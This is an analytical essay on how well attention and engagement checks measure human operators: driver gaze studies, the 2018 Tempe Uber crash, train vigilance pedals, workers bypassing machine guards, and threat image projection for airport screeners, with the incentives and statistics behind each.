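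The reminders made drivers keep their eyes on the road much more, but 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%.

Half of the 60 trained drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, and seven of the nine had a hand on the wheel beforehand. Among the 30 drivers without this rule, seven crashed. These groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit from holding the wheel, but holding it clearly didn't guarantee that a driver would steer.

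In interviews, most of the drivers who crashed said they had either expected the car to deal with the object or realized too late that it wouldn't. One said he hadn't intervened "because I trusted the car". Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had seen the object but wrongly predicted what the car would do.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined the recordings of the same 76 drivers. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the object; another 26 reported low trust. High-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. The rule about hands made no significant difference to when drivers steered.

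The link with trust is striking, but drivers rated their trust after the event. Someone who has just hit a rubbish bag may explain why he did nothing by saying that he trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore report an association and don't claim that trust caused the crashes.

A more serious objection is that hitting a rubbish bag on a test track may be a reasonable choice. The drivers knew they were in a study, researchers sat behind them, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. The inflatable car, which drivers hit about as often as the bag (8 of 30 drivers compared with 13 of 46), didn't look like a real car. But deliberate choice probably explains only some of the crashes, since most of the drivers who crashed cited trust in the car or a late realization. No group drove by hand, so the experiments don't show how many of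 the crashes the automation caused.

The lack of a manual group matters less for designing an engagement check. The drivers who crashed had their eyes on the object, and some also had their hands on the wheel. A car that checked both would have classified those drivers as engaged.

### What a busy mind does to the eyes

Even if looking at the road doesn't show that a driver is paying attention, the pattern of their gaze might. Earlier studies found that drivers doing mental work tend to stare at the centre of the road and check their mirrors less, so a camera might detect distraction when a driver's eyes move too little.

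*Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (Halin, Deliège and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 29 drivers in a simulator. Each drove the same route six times, in three levels of traffic, with and without a voice asking them to add two-digit numbers. They were free to use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. An infrared camera recorded where they looked.

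Over whole drives, contrary to what the earlier studies suggested, drivers who had sums to do looked at the centre of the road less than drivers without sums (73.3% of the time, compared with 76.1%). Halin and colleagues found the explanation by separating the few seconds of each calculation from the gaps between them. Gaze narrowed during the sums, then spread out more widely than in drives without sums. A system that averaged gaze over several minutes would miss the distraction, or even classify the wider gaze as greater alertness.

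Cruise control also narrowed drivers' gaze, by about as much as the arithmetic did. The sideways spread (the standard deviation of the gaze angle) was:

| Condition | Sideways spread of gaze |
|---|---|
| Between sums | 8.1° to 8.4°, depending on traffic |
| During sums | 6.6° to 7.3° |
| Cruise control off | 8.7° |
| Cruise control on | 7.3° |

A camera that treated narrow gaze as a sign of distraction might therefore flag drivers for using cruise control. Cruise control may not have caused the whole difference in gaze, because drivers chose when to turn it on and may have done so on easier stretches of road. A camera in an ordinary car would also have trouble separating the effect of cruise control from that of an easier road.

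Different kinds of mental work also affect the eyes differently. *Steering through Time* (Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study of 38 people. While the car drove itself, each person spent time doing nothing else, talking on the phone, and doing a "2-back" task, which requires constantly recalling the item from two steps earlier in a sequence. They then had to take over for a pedestrian or a crash scene. Drivers' eyes rested on each point for a shorter time during phone calls. The 2-back task, though demanding, made no detectable difference compared with doing nothing else. In the one participant whose brain recording the paper shows, blood oxygen at the front of the brain rose clearly during the 2-back task and moderately during conversation. A monitor that relied on how long the eyes rest on each point might detect the phone call and miss the harder task.

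### Coming back to the road

A driver who has stopped attending also needs time to recover. According to *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, one reason is that he has to re-establish the link between his eyes and his hands. His eyes continually guide his hands when he steers, but this link breaks down when the car steers for him.

A request to take over can also draw a driver's eyes to the dashboard when he most needs to look outside. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, cite an earlier study in which drivers looked at the road 41.2% of the time when the car was driving and 75.4% when they were. When the car asked them to take over, the share of gaze on the instruments rose to 40%, then fell below 30% once they were driving again.

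Cai and colleagues tracked the eyes of 34 drivers in a simulated car that switched repeatedly between automated and manual driving. While the car drove itself, they looked for long periods at a tablet that displayed the speed limit, upcoming roadworks and how well the car could perceive its surroundings. A simple gaze camera would count this as looking away from the road, but a conscientious supervisor might well look at the tablet to check the car's perception.

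A well-timed warning can make up for much of this. In another test-track experiment in Sweden, the car asked drivers to take over shortly before a hazard came into view, and all of them did so and avoided it. But a car can only make this request for problems it detects. The drivers who hit the rubbish bag got no request because the car hadn't detected the bag.

### Learning when the next reminder will come

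Drivers also learn how a particular check behaves. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month. Together they covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention. About half the time, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to register.

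The drivers soon learned the sequence of reminders. They usually responded within a few seconds, and after the first week far fewer reminders escalated to more urgent warnings. But they kept doing other things between reminders, pausing only long enough to nudge the wheel.

The study is small and covers one model, but the behaviour is what one would expect from the laboratory experiments in which observers rested between regular events. Such a driver responds more promptly each week, so he appears more attentive by the car's measure. If each response gives him 30 seconds, he can read a message for 25 and look up for the last five. Irregular timing would make this harder to plan, and East Germany's railway tried it with the random light on its Sifa 86, but a driver could still go back to his phone after each response.

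### Tempe, 2018

Even someone whose job is to watch the road may look away. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was alone in the driver's seat with a television show streaming on her phone. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she looked up about a second before the impact.

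The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It reclassified her several times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and was relying on the operator to act. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

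The car was travelling at about 43 mph and was roughly 108 metres from Herzberg when it first detected her. From that speed, a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and then braked hard, at 7 m/s², would have stopped in about 55 metres. Vasquez might have seen Herzberg later than the sensors detected her because it was dark, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

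Uber had a camera recording the operator, so it had the evidence it needed to discover that someone was watching a phone. But nothing in the car responded when the operator looked down, and the NTSB found that supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber's engagement check had a sensor but no decision rule or consequence that could work in time.

Until about five months before the crash, Uber had put two people in each test car. The second mainly recorded events on a computer and might not have seen Herzberg in time, but would probably have noticed a television show playing in the next seat. The NTSB attributed the crash to Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and failure to address their complacency among the contributing factors. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

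The Tempe crash happened mainly because the supervisor wasn't watching the road, and a camera that sounded an alarm might have prevented it. But a supervisor who looked up every time an alarm sounded could still have waited for the car to brake, as the drivers on the Swedish track did. Herzberg's death shows that waiting isn't safe, because by the time it was clear that the car wouldn't brake, there was almost no time left to act.

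### Signals that might separate attention from gaze

Researchers have several candidates for a better signal, and most of the evidence comes from simulators and test tracks.

| Signal | Where researchers tested it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually narrow gaze | Simulator, 29 drivers | Cruise control narrows gaze too |
| Slow return of the eyes after a reminder | Test track, 76 drivers | Needs reminders, and drivers can learn to respond quickly |
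| Blood oxygen at the front of the brain | Simulator pilot, 38 people | Driver has to wear sensors on the forehead |
| Heart rate and skin conductance, combined with video | Recordings labelled by driving scenario | Less reliable for some groups of drivers |

The slow return of the eyes comes closest to predicting a missed event. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, a further analysis of the Swedish drivers linked three patterns in the preceding half hour to a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road too little, staring too fixedly at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. Looking at the road too little was the most common, appearing in 70% of the drivers who crashed. Its value as a warning also depends on how many of the drivers who didn't crash showed it. If half of them did, an alarm based on it would sound for about 15 of the 21 drivers who crashed and 27 or 28 of the 55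 who didn't.

Bodily signals may reveal mental effort without showing what the effort is for. Qiu and colleagues tested a system that classified demand better when it combined video with heart rate and skin conductance than when it used video or bodily signals alone. But they based their demand labels on the driving scenario, so a "high-demand" driver might have been concentrating hard on the road.

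People also differ a great deal. Hakiminejad and colleagues had their participants wear a wristband for a week before the simulator session. Differences between people accounted for about 82% of the variation in one measure of heartbeat during sleep, and changes within the same person over time accounted for the other 18%. A monitor that used one threshold for everyone would therefore partly measure differences between drivers. It would first need a baseline for each driver, which is difficult to get in a hire car.

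None of these signals directly measures whether a driver correctly predicts what the car will do, which is what the Swedish drivers got wrong. A European patent application, *System and Method for Detecting and/or Preventing Automation Expectation Mismatch in Vehicle* (2020), describes a way to estimate the risk that a driver expects more of the automation than it can do. That is the right risk to estimate, but a patent application doesn't have to show that the invention works on the road.

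*Automation Aftereffects*, a test-track study of 17 drivers by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, says that nobody knows how far simulator findings about driving after automation carry over to real roads. Some of the sensors do work on real roads; for example, researchers have recorded heart rate and breathing in nine people using Autopilot on a motorway. This shows that the signals can be measured in traffic, but not that they identify drivers who are about to miss something.

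Recording enough missed hazards to study would take a lot of driving. Suppose that a car fails to handle a hazard once every 20,000 km and its driver misses one such hazard in ten. To collect 50 missed hazards, researchers would have to record 10 million km of driving. Staging the hazards would be much faster, but drivers who suspect a hazard is staged may not behave as they would on an ordinary trip.

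## Motive: why operators and employers defeat the checks

The drivers who hit the obstacle on the Swedish test track passed the eye and hand checks without trying to cheat. Other operators defeat such checks on purpose, and some of their employers are content to let them. Which operators are likely to cheat, and who is likely to catch them, depends on who gains when an operator passes a check by cheating.

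### Who gains

Often only the operator gains from defeating the check. A train driver rests his foot, a ship's officer gets a quiet watch, or a Tesla owner with an Autopilot Buddy on the wheel reads his messages. Any employer gets only a higher risk of a crash, so it has good reason to look for flagsticks holding down pedals and alarms that have been switched off.

An employer can also gain at the operator's expense. Suppose a shipping company saves a wage by taking the lookout off the night watch and tells the officer to record one in the log anyway. The officer has more work and less company, and he has signed a false record. He may keep quiet for fear of losing his job, but he has a motive to tell a union or an inspector.

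False passes are hardest to detect when they suit both the operator and the employer. A machinist on piecework earns more if he runs his machine with the guard open, and his employer has more parts to sell, so neither wants to report it. The employer also keeps the inspection sheets and training records that an outside inspector will ask to see. Investigators discovered the *BBC Marmara*'s false lookout records only after the ship had run aground.

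### When defeat pays

Let B be the value to the operator of the effort he saves, C the cost of the trick, p the chance that someone catches him and F the penalty. Defeat pays when

B > C + pF

Suppose a train driver would pay $5 a shift to be rid of his pedal, wedging it down costs him $1 worth of trouble, and the penalty for being caught is a month's pay, or $8,000. He then breaks even if the chance of detection is 1 in 2,000 per shift.

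| Who is looking | Chance of detection per shift | Trick plus expected penalty | Does defeat pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor who wants to find defeats | 1 in 1,000 | $9.00 | No |
| Only an outside inspector | 1 in 10,000 | $1.80 | Yes |

If the supervisor stops looking because the railway also gains from the wedged pedal, the penalty would have to exceed $40,000 to deter the driver. A more comfortable pedal would work better. If wedging it saved him less than $1 worth of effort, he would have no reason to do it, even if nobody ever looked.

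The numbers are invented, and few drivers do this calculation. A careful driver would also include the expected loss from an accident. But if he has wedged the pedal on hundreds of shifts without an accident, he will probably estimate that loss at close to zero.

In the United States, the penalties for tampering stem from the law that Congress passed after the collision at Chase. Part 218 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers locomotive equipment that checks whether the engineer is alert, enforces signals or records data. An employee who breaks the rules on tampering faces a civil penalty, and the Federal Railroad Administration can bar him from safety-sensitive work. A railroad that runs a train with a disabled device is also liable. After the inflation adjustment at the end of 2024, the maximum penalty was $36,439 for an ordinary violation and $145,754 for the worst violations,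 such as gross negligence that causes a death. An engineer also loses his certificate for 30 days after a first incident, and for three years if he has a fourth incident within three years.

Losing a month's work is a serious penalty for an engineer, but a $36,439 fine is much less serious for a large railroad unless inspectors find disabled devices often. Managers can also face penalties. DGUV, the federation of German accident insurers, describes a case in which people from maintenance and production management had to pay fines.

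### Tolerance at State Rail

An employer can let a vigilance device keep registering a driver as in control when no one is, without having planned or hidden the problem. In 1988, an instructor warned Sydney's State Rail Authority in a memo that a driver's legs could hold down the pedal on its Tangara trains, and the authority let the problem continue for 14 more years.

State Rail seems to have forgotten some of what it knew. The instructor who wrote the 1988 memo had also noticed that a driver could hold the pedal down by jamming his feet under a heater. Five days after the accident, a driver reported much the same thing. Investigators for the NSW Ministry of Transport found that in all its documents about his report, State Rail appeared to assume that nobody there had known of the problem.

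A register of hazards is meant to prevent this. State Rail's safety management system called for one, with regular reviews, but the investigators found none. State Rail had a list of priority hazards for 2002, but the pedal wasn't on it. State Rail still rated itself mostly "fully compliant" with its own standards for identifying and controlling hazards, and the state's rail safety regulator accepted the paperwork. The officers who assessed it had no training in safety management systems, and the investigators found no sign that the regulator had done a targeted audit of the system.

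Drivers told the investigators that they had little motivation to report hazards, partly because they thought reporting would change nothing. State Rail's database received about 1,000 incident reports a month, but few if any were voluntary reports of something that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Supervisors did not detect or report the drivers' tricks for defeating the pedal either.

Leaving the pedal unchanged let drivers rest their feet and saved State Rail the cost of a redesign or of a timed vigilance system, which several other types of train in New South Wales already had. The investigators blamed a defective safety management system and managers who failed to act on what they had read, but didn't show that any manager had weighed the cost against the risk and chosen to save the money.

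According to Rail Express's *NSW State Rail failed to manage safety* (2004), the official report also criticized State Rail for relying on accident trends to identify risks. Accident trends are a poor way to judge a dead-man's pedal, which matters only when a driver collapses. If that happened on a Tangara once every 20 years on average, the fleet would have about an even chance of going 14 years without such an accident even if the pedal were useless.

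The pedal fault at State Rail could continue without anyone deciding to allow it, so penalties for tampering, which deter deliberate acts, would not have solved the problem. It would have been more useful to make one named person responsible for either fixing the pedal or signing a statement that the risk was acceptable.

### The 37% figure

Good figures on defeated pedals and watch alarms are hard to find, but German accident insurers have studied a similar problem with machine guards. A guard keeps a worker's hands away from moving parts and doesn't test his attention. But he has much the same reason to get around it, because it slows him down to protect against a danger that seldom appears.

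*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) investigated guards and other protective devices in metalworking firms. It defined bypassing as making a protective device ineffective, by any means, so that someone uses the machine in a way its designer didn't intend or without the necessary protection.

Other writers often cite the study for a figure of about 37%, which is an estimate from a survey. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), for example, states that the study "has shown" that around 37% of protective devices on machinery are defeated, temporarily or permanently. In the survey, 940 people filled in a short questionnaire in 2004 and estimated just under 37%. About 65% of the respondents were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were people from industry on training courses. The firms' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate, just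 under a third. Nobody counted the devices. HVBG, the insurers' federation at the time, which published the study, thought that a full count across some 133,000 firms would paralyse the insurers for years.

HVBG's evidence about motive is better because it comes from 202 actual cases. Inspectors filled in a longer questionnaire when they found a bypassed device on a visit or when staff pointed one out. The cases show who knew about the bypassing and what people gained from it. They can't show how common bypassing is, and they probably include too many that were easy to spot.

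The firm tolerated the bypass in almost 60% of the cases and expected operators to do it in about 14%. When HVBG asked operators what they gained, about a quarter mentioned faster work and higher output. Others said they could see the work better or clear faults more efficiently. Many of these bypasses therefore suited both the employer, who got more output, and the operator, whose work became more convenient.

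Bypassing took about 12 minutes on average. The respondents thought operators could quickly undo 90% of the bypasses, so a firm given some notice of an inspection could have its guards working when the inspector arrived.

Some operators had little choice, because about 30% to 40% of the machines with a device bypassed for automatic running or setting up offered no safe alternative. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown the firm how to bypass the device. More than half of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment wasn't the main problem.

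Operators also thought the danger from bypassing was small, rating it 2.53 on average on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), while inspectors rated it 4.23. Inspectors may overestimate the risk because they see the accidents, whereas operators mostly see days when nothing happens. The machines in the sample had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, though HVBG noted that bypassing didn't necessarily cause all of them.

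### The later survey

DGUV, which replaced HVBG, repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022. For its *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 people, most of them safety specialists, answered an online questionnaire. They estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%.

Of the respondents, 57.3% thought that defeat had become less common over the previous decade. However, the later figure for defeat is not directly comparable with the earlier 37%, because it is a share of machines in all industries, and the 37% was a share of devices in metalworking. The closest comparison is the later figure for wood and metal firms, which is 39.6% in the English edition but 29.6% in the German original, DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*. Anyone who relied on the English edition could conclude that nothing had improved.

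About half of the respondents said that a superior had known of a defeated safeguard in their firm, and only about 17% could rule it out. DGUV compared the two groups:

| | A superior knew of a defeat | No superior knew |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Firms that had had an accident caused by defeat | 36.8% | 17.9% |

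DGUV treats a manager's knowledge of defeated safeguards as tolerance and concludes that managers have a huge influence on how often workers defeat them. This is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. Managers at a firm with many defeated machines have more chances to notice one, so managers' knowledge would rise with the rate of defeat even if they had no influence on it. Small firms also had both more defeated machines and more managers who knew, perhaps because their bosses work on the shop floor.

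Eurogip's *Germany handling of machine safety devices in question* quotes Stefan Otto, a machine safety expert at DGUV's research institute, as saying that until tamper-proof devices are available everywhere, "superiors are the best protection". That may well be true when only the operator gains from defeating a device, but a superior whose output figures also benefit is a much less reliable inspector.

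### Scoring the incentive

Otto's institute, the IFA, has developed a way to estimate how strongly a machine tempts people to bypass its safeguards. The assessor considers each protective device and each task that someone carries out in the area it protects. IFA's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) sets out the original scheme, which works roughly like this:

1. Does the machine's current operating mode allow for this task? If not, stop.
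2. Can someone do the task without bypassing the device? If not, stop.
3. Imagine that the device isn't there, and list what would get better, such as the speed of work or the view of the workpiece.
4. Rate how large each benefit is. The ratings determine the incentive.

A "no" to either question fails the machine and ends the scoring. IFA's *A new app* (2018) explains that such a machine isn't safe, however small the other benefits are. If both answers are "yes", even a minor benefit counts as some incentive. The method is now part of the international standard for interlocks on guards, and IFA's free web application, *MaSeM*, does the scoring and writes the report.

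The same questions apply to an engagement check. At Marceline, the engineer's foot came off the pedal when he leaned out to see the signals, so an assessor would have stopped at the second question. On a long run in clear weather, the driver can keep his foot down, but he would still benefit from relief from cramp.

The score estimates B in the decision rule but leaves out the chance of detection and the penalty, and it depends on the assessor's judgement. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) reports a trial in Quebec of a broader version that estimates the probability of bypassing. Five safety practitioners in four plants used it on 18 machines and 37 activities and gave it a satisfaction score of 82%. But they chose machines whose safeguards people in their plants were already bypassing, so the trial can't show whether the tool would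 give lower scores to machines whose safeguards people leave alone.

### Making a check harder to defeat

A designer who can't remove the incentive can make the trick harder to perform or easier to detect. One way is to require repeated presses, as the Sifa and the ship's watch alarm do, so that tying the control down doesn't work. Some factory presses have a two-hand control, which the operator must push with both hands and release before the next stroke. But according to the international standard for two-hand controls, designers can't fully protect them from defeat. Repeated presses also give a busy operator more to do, and so more reason to defeat the control.

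A designer can also require a signal that varies. A weight on a steering wheel applies a steady torque, while the force from a human hand varies, so software could reject a torque that never changes. This check stops a simple weight but not a motor that imitates a hand. It may also reject a calm driver on a straight road, whose grip hardly changes for minutes at a time.

Two independent sensors are harder to trick than one if the operator has to satisfy both. If a trick gets past each sensor one time in ten, it gets past both one time in a hundred, assuming that no single act, such as disconnecting a shared power supply, can defeat both. The Tangara's pedal and twist handle didn't give this protection because the driver had to satisfy only one of them. Requiring both also causes more false alarms. If each sensor raises a false alarm in 2% of checks, the pair raises one in about 4%.

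A machine can be designed not to run when its sensor is blocked, instead of falling back on a weaker check as Teslas do, so operators gain nothing by covering the camera. But sensors also break. If a broken sensor keeps a locomotive in the depot, the railway loses money and will want an override, which a manager in a hurry can also use when the sensor works.

An event recorder can preserve evidence of a defeat, but it is useless if nobody looks at the recordings, and Uber rarely looked at its own before the Tempe crash. The NSW Ministry of Transport's investigators thought that if State Rail had switched on its trains' recorders and read them, it might have discovered how often drivers were speeding on the line south of Waterfall. A reader can't tell from pedal pressure alone whether a foot or a flagstick was holding the pedal down, so he has to compare the record with something else, such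 as whether the driver braked for the signals. When the employer also gains from the defeat, someone who doesn't work for the employer should read the recordings.

### Wells Fargo's keyboards

Office workers defeat engagement checks too. In May 2024 the US bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees in its wealth and investment management business. The bank's filings with Finra, which regulates US brokers, gave the reason as "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work", Bloomberg reported that June.

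The bank used keyboard activity as a proxy for whether its employees were working. The signal varies, but a cheap gadget or a short program can produce it all day. The filings didn't explain what the employees had used or how the bank found out.

As far as anyone can tell, only the employees gained. The bank had good reason to investigate because it was paying for work it might not be getting. Investigating would have been harder if managers had also earned bonuses for their teams' recorded activity.

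A keyboard check also gives false alarms. An adviser who spends an hour on the phone with a client, or reading a long contract, presses hardly any keys. If his employer counts that hour as idle, he has a reason to fake activity even though he is working. The public filings don't show whether any of the dismissed employees were in that position.

### Does monitoring breed evasion?

Monitoring may itself make people behave worse. The management researcher Chase Thiel and colleagues tested this with 200 US employees, giving them tasks and an opportunity to cheat. Those told they were under electronic surveillance were more likely to cheat. The researchers suggested that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct, and they found that the effect was weaker when people thought their employer treated them fairly.

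This warning applies to offices, but less well to train cabs, where a driver who cheats on a task may also be risking his own life. A check can also be worth having even if it annoys some people into evading it. For example, courts impose ignition interlocks, which stop a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test, on people with an obvious reason to evade them. *Evaluating Driver Perceptions of Integrated Safety Monitoring Systems for Alcohol Impairment* (Patibandla and Greer, 2025) cites a study of first-time drunk-driving offenders in New Mexico. Those with interlocks reoffended at 2.6% a year, compared with 7.1% for those without. After the devices were removed, the rate rose to 4.9%. Offenders who had an interlock fitted may have been more cautious to begin with, but the rise after removal suggests that the device prevented some reoffending.

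Patibandla and Greer also surveyed 115 people in the US about monitoring in cars. Respondents preferred unobtrusive systems, such as eye-tracking cameras, to alcohol detectors that restrict the driver. Many wanted the car to process the data itself instead of sending it elsewhere. They were more willing to change their driving in response to a system they trusted to be accurate. The researchers recruited them through flyers at research laboratories and through local networks that included people in technology, who may be more comfortable with cameras than most drivers. Survey answers are also weak evidence of how people will behave after repeated false alarms.

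In the later German machine survey, 45.4% of the safety specialists who responded said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, which workers have to open and close. The figure was 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches in but otherwise don't interfere with the work. DGUV attributes the difference to workers finding these devices less of a hindrance. This suggests that much evasion comes from the work a check adds, but it tells us little about privacy as a motive, because light barriers don't record anyone's face.

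## Performance: tests with a known right answer

Wells Fargo's employees could fake keyboard activity because pressing keys was not their job. A check is harder to fake if it measures the job itself. A tester can slip events that call for a particular response into the operator's ordinary work, then count how many the operator handles correctly. The obstacles on the Swedish test track were such events.

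Many airports test their security screeners this way every day. While screeners inspect X-ray images of passengers' bags, a computer sometimes adds a bomb, gun or knife to the picture. Airports call this threat image projection, or TIP.

### Fake bombs in real bags

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million test images and 728 screeners. The system there worked like this:

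1. The airport kept a library of about 1,000 X-ray images of prohibited items for each of its two types of X-ray machine. At least 600 of them showed bombs. Each item appeared from four angles, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year.
2. The computer picked about 2.9% of bags at random. The usual range is 1% to 4%.
3. It merged an image from the library with the X-ray image of the bag, in a random position.
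4. A screener who suspected a prohibited item pressed a button, and the screen immediately showed whether it was a test. If it was, she examined the bag again without the added image. If it wasn't, staff searched the bag or tested it for traces of explosives.
5. If she didn't press the button, the computer recorded a miss.

A screener's score is her hit rate, the share of test images she catches. Under EU rules, a screener who scores below a minimum must do extra training and pass a test before she resumes screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

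### Why people miss what they rarely see

TIP also makes threats appear more often, which matters because people are worse at finding rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

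Other researchers have found the same pattern with other tasks:

| Task | Missed when half the images had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, 2005 experiment | 7% | 30% (1 image in 100) |
| Tools, later replication | 10% | 31% (1 in 50) |
| Weapons in X-ray images of bags | 20% | 46% (1 in 50) |
| Cancers in mammograms | 12% | 30% (about 1 in 100) |

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners miss rare targets too. The effect may be even larger for the rarest items. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

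Part of the explanation is that caution about rare events usually makes sense. Let p be the share of images with a target, W the cost of a needless alarm and M the cost of a miss. To keep the total cost down, a searcher should report a target only if what she sees is at least L times as likely with a target there as without one, where

L = ((1 − p) / p) × (W / M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, L is 1 when half the images have a target and 99 when one in a hundred does. An airport doesn't want its screeners to demand that much evidence, because missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag. But a screener who has seen thousands of harmless bags may still expect the next one to be harmless.

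Haste also contributes to misses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, the source of the tool replication in the table, Fleck and Mitroff gave half of their 20 volunteers a key for reversing their previous answer. Volunteers with this key missed only 10% of the rare tools. They had often noticed the tool just after pressing "absent". Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity explained radiologists' misses, since radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

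The mammogram figures suggest that it does explain some of them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where they missed 12% of the cancers on average, and all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The comparison isn't perfect, because the radiologists had less reason to hold back in the laboratory, where a false alarm didn't call a healthy woman back for more tests. But a difference this large is hard to explain by slips of the finger.

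### Whether inserted events improve detection

If rarity causes misses, adding fake targets should reduce them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) with students who searched for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment, scattering fake targets through the task, with feedback after each, raised detection of real targets from 68.0% to 75.6% without significantly changing false alarms.

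The benefit depended on what the extra targets were. In another experiment, when all the extra targets were the same letter, students got no better at finding the other target letter. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the target they had met most often and didn't inspect more of the display, which may explain this. If screeners behave the same way, TIP helps them find the kinds of weapon in the library but does little to help them find other kinds.

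These participants were students looking for letters, and results for professional tasks are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram. A hospital that already pays for a second reader may therefore detect few additional cancers by inserting test cases, though it would still learn how well its readers perform.

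### What a score shows

To find out whether TIP scores reflect the ability to find real weapons, Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which the airport sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher than another's had nearly 50% better odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. TIP scores therefore reflect skill at finding real items, but they overstate it, since screeners caught a larger share of the test images than of the real items.

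Ranking screeners takes a lot of test images. Psychologists call the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, instead of luck, the reliability of a test. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long should have reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

At this airport, it took an average of 125 images to reach a reliability of 0.7. The recommended minimum is 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual, which would take 214 images according to the formula. The average screener saw 345 images in half a year, so she would need nearly four months to see 214.

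Finding out whether anyone is watching at all takes far fewer. Suppose that a tester inserts ten events and passes an operator who catches at least seven. If the operator catches each event with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of passing is the sum, for k from 7 to 10, of

C(10, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of ten. Suppose also that an attentive operator catches 90% of events, and that an absent one gets 10% right by luck. Someone who attends half the time then catches 50%.

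| Operator | Catches | Passes with 7 of 10 | Passes with 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends throughout | 90% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Attends three-quarters of the time | 70% | 65% | 1.6% |
| Attends half the time | 50% | 17% | Less than 1 in a billion |
| Absent | 10% | 9 in a million | Practically never |

Ten events are enough to detect an absent operator, but not one whose attention comes and goes. A hundred events would detect both, but at an insertion rate of 2.9% they would take about 3,400 bags. A busy screener might screen that many in a few shifts. A supervisor who reviews 20 decisions a day would need about eight months, and the result would be his average performance over that period, which wouldn't show whether he was paying attention on the day something went wrong.

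The tester also has to spread the events out. If all ten came in one half-hour, an operator who was attentive for half of such periods and absent for the others would pass about 49% of the time, compared with 17% if the events were spread out. Spreading them out also picks up any decline during a shift. *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of the Swiss research centre CASRA, reports that this decline can start after ten minutes under a high workload.

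Another weakness of using a hit rate alone is that an operator who raises the alarm every time will catch every test. At an airport, this would soon be noticed because it would stop the queue. Where false alarms are less conspicuous, the tester has to count them too, or mix harmless cases with the dangerous ones, as Evans and colleagues did.

### Recognizing, misplacing and ignoring tests

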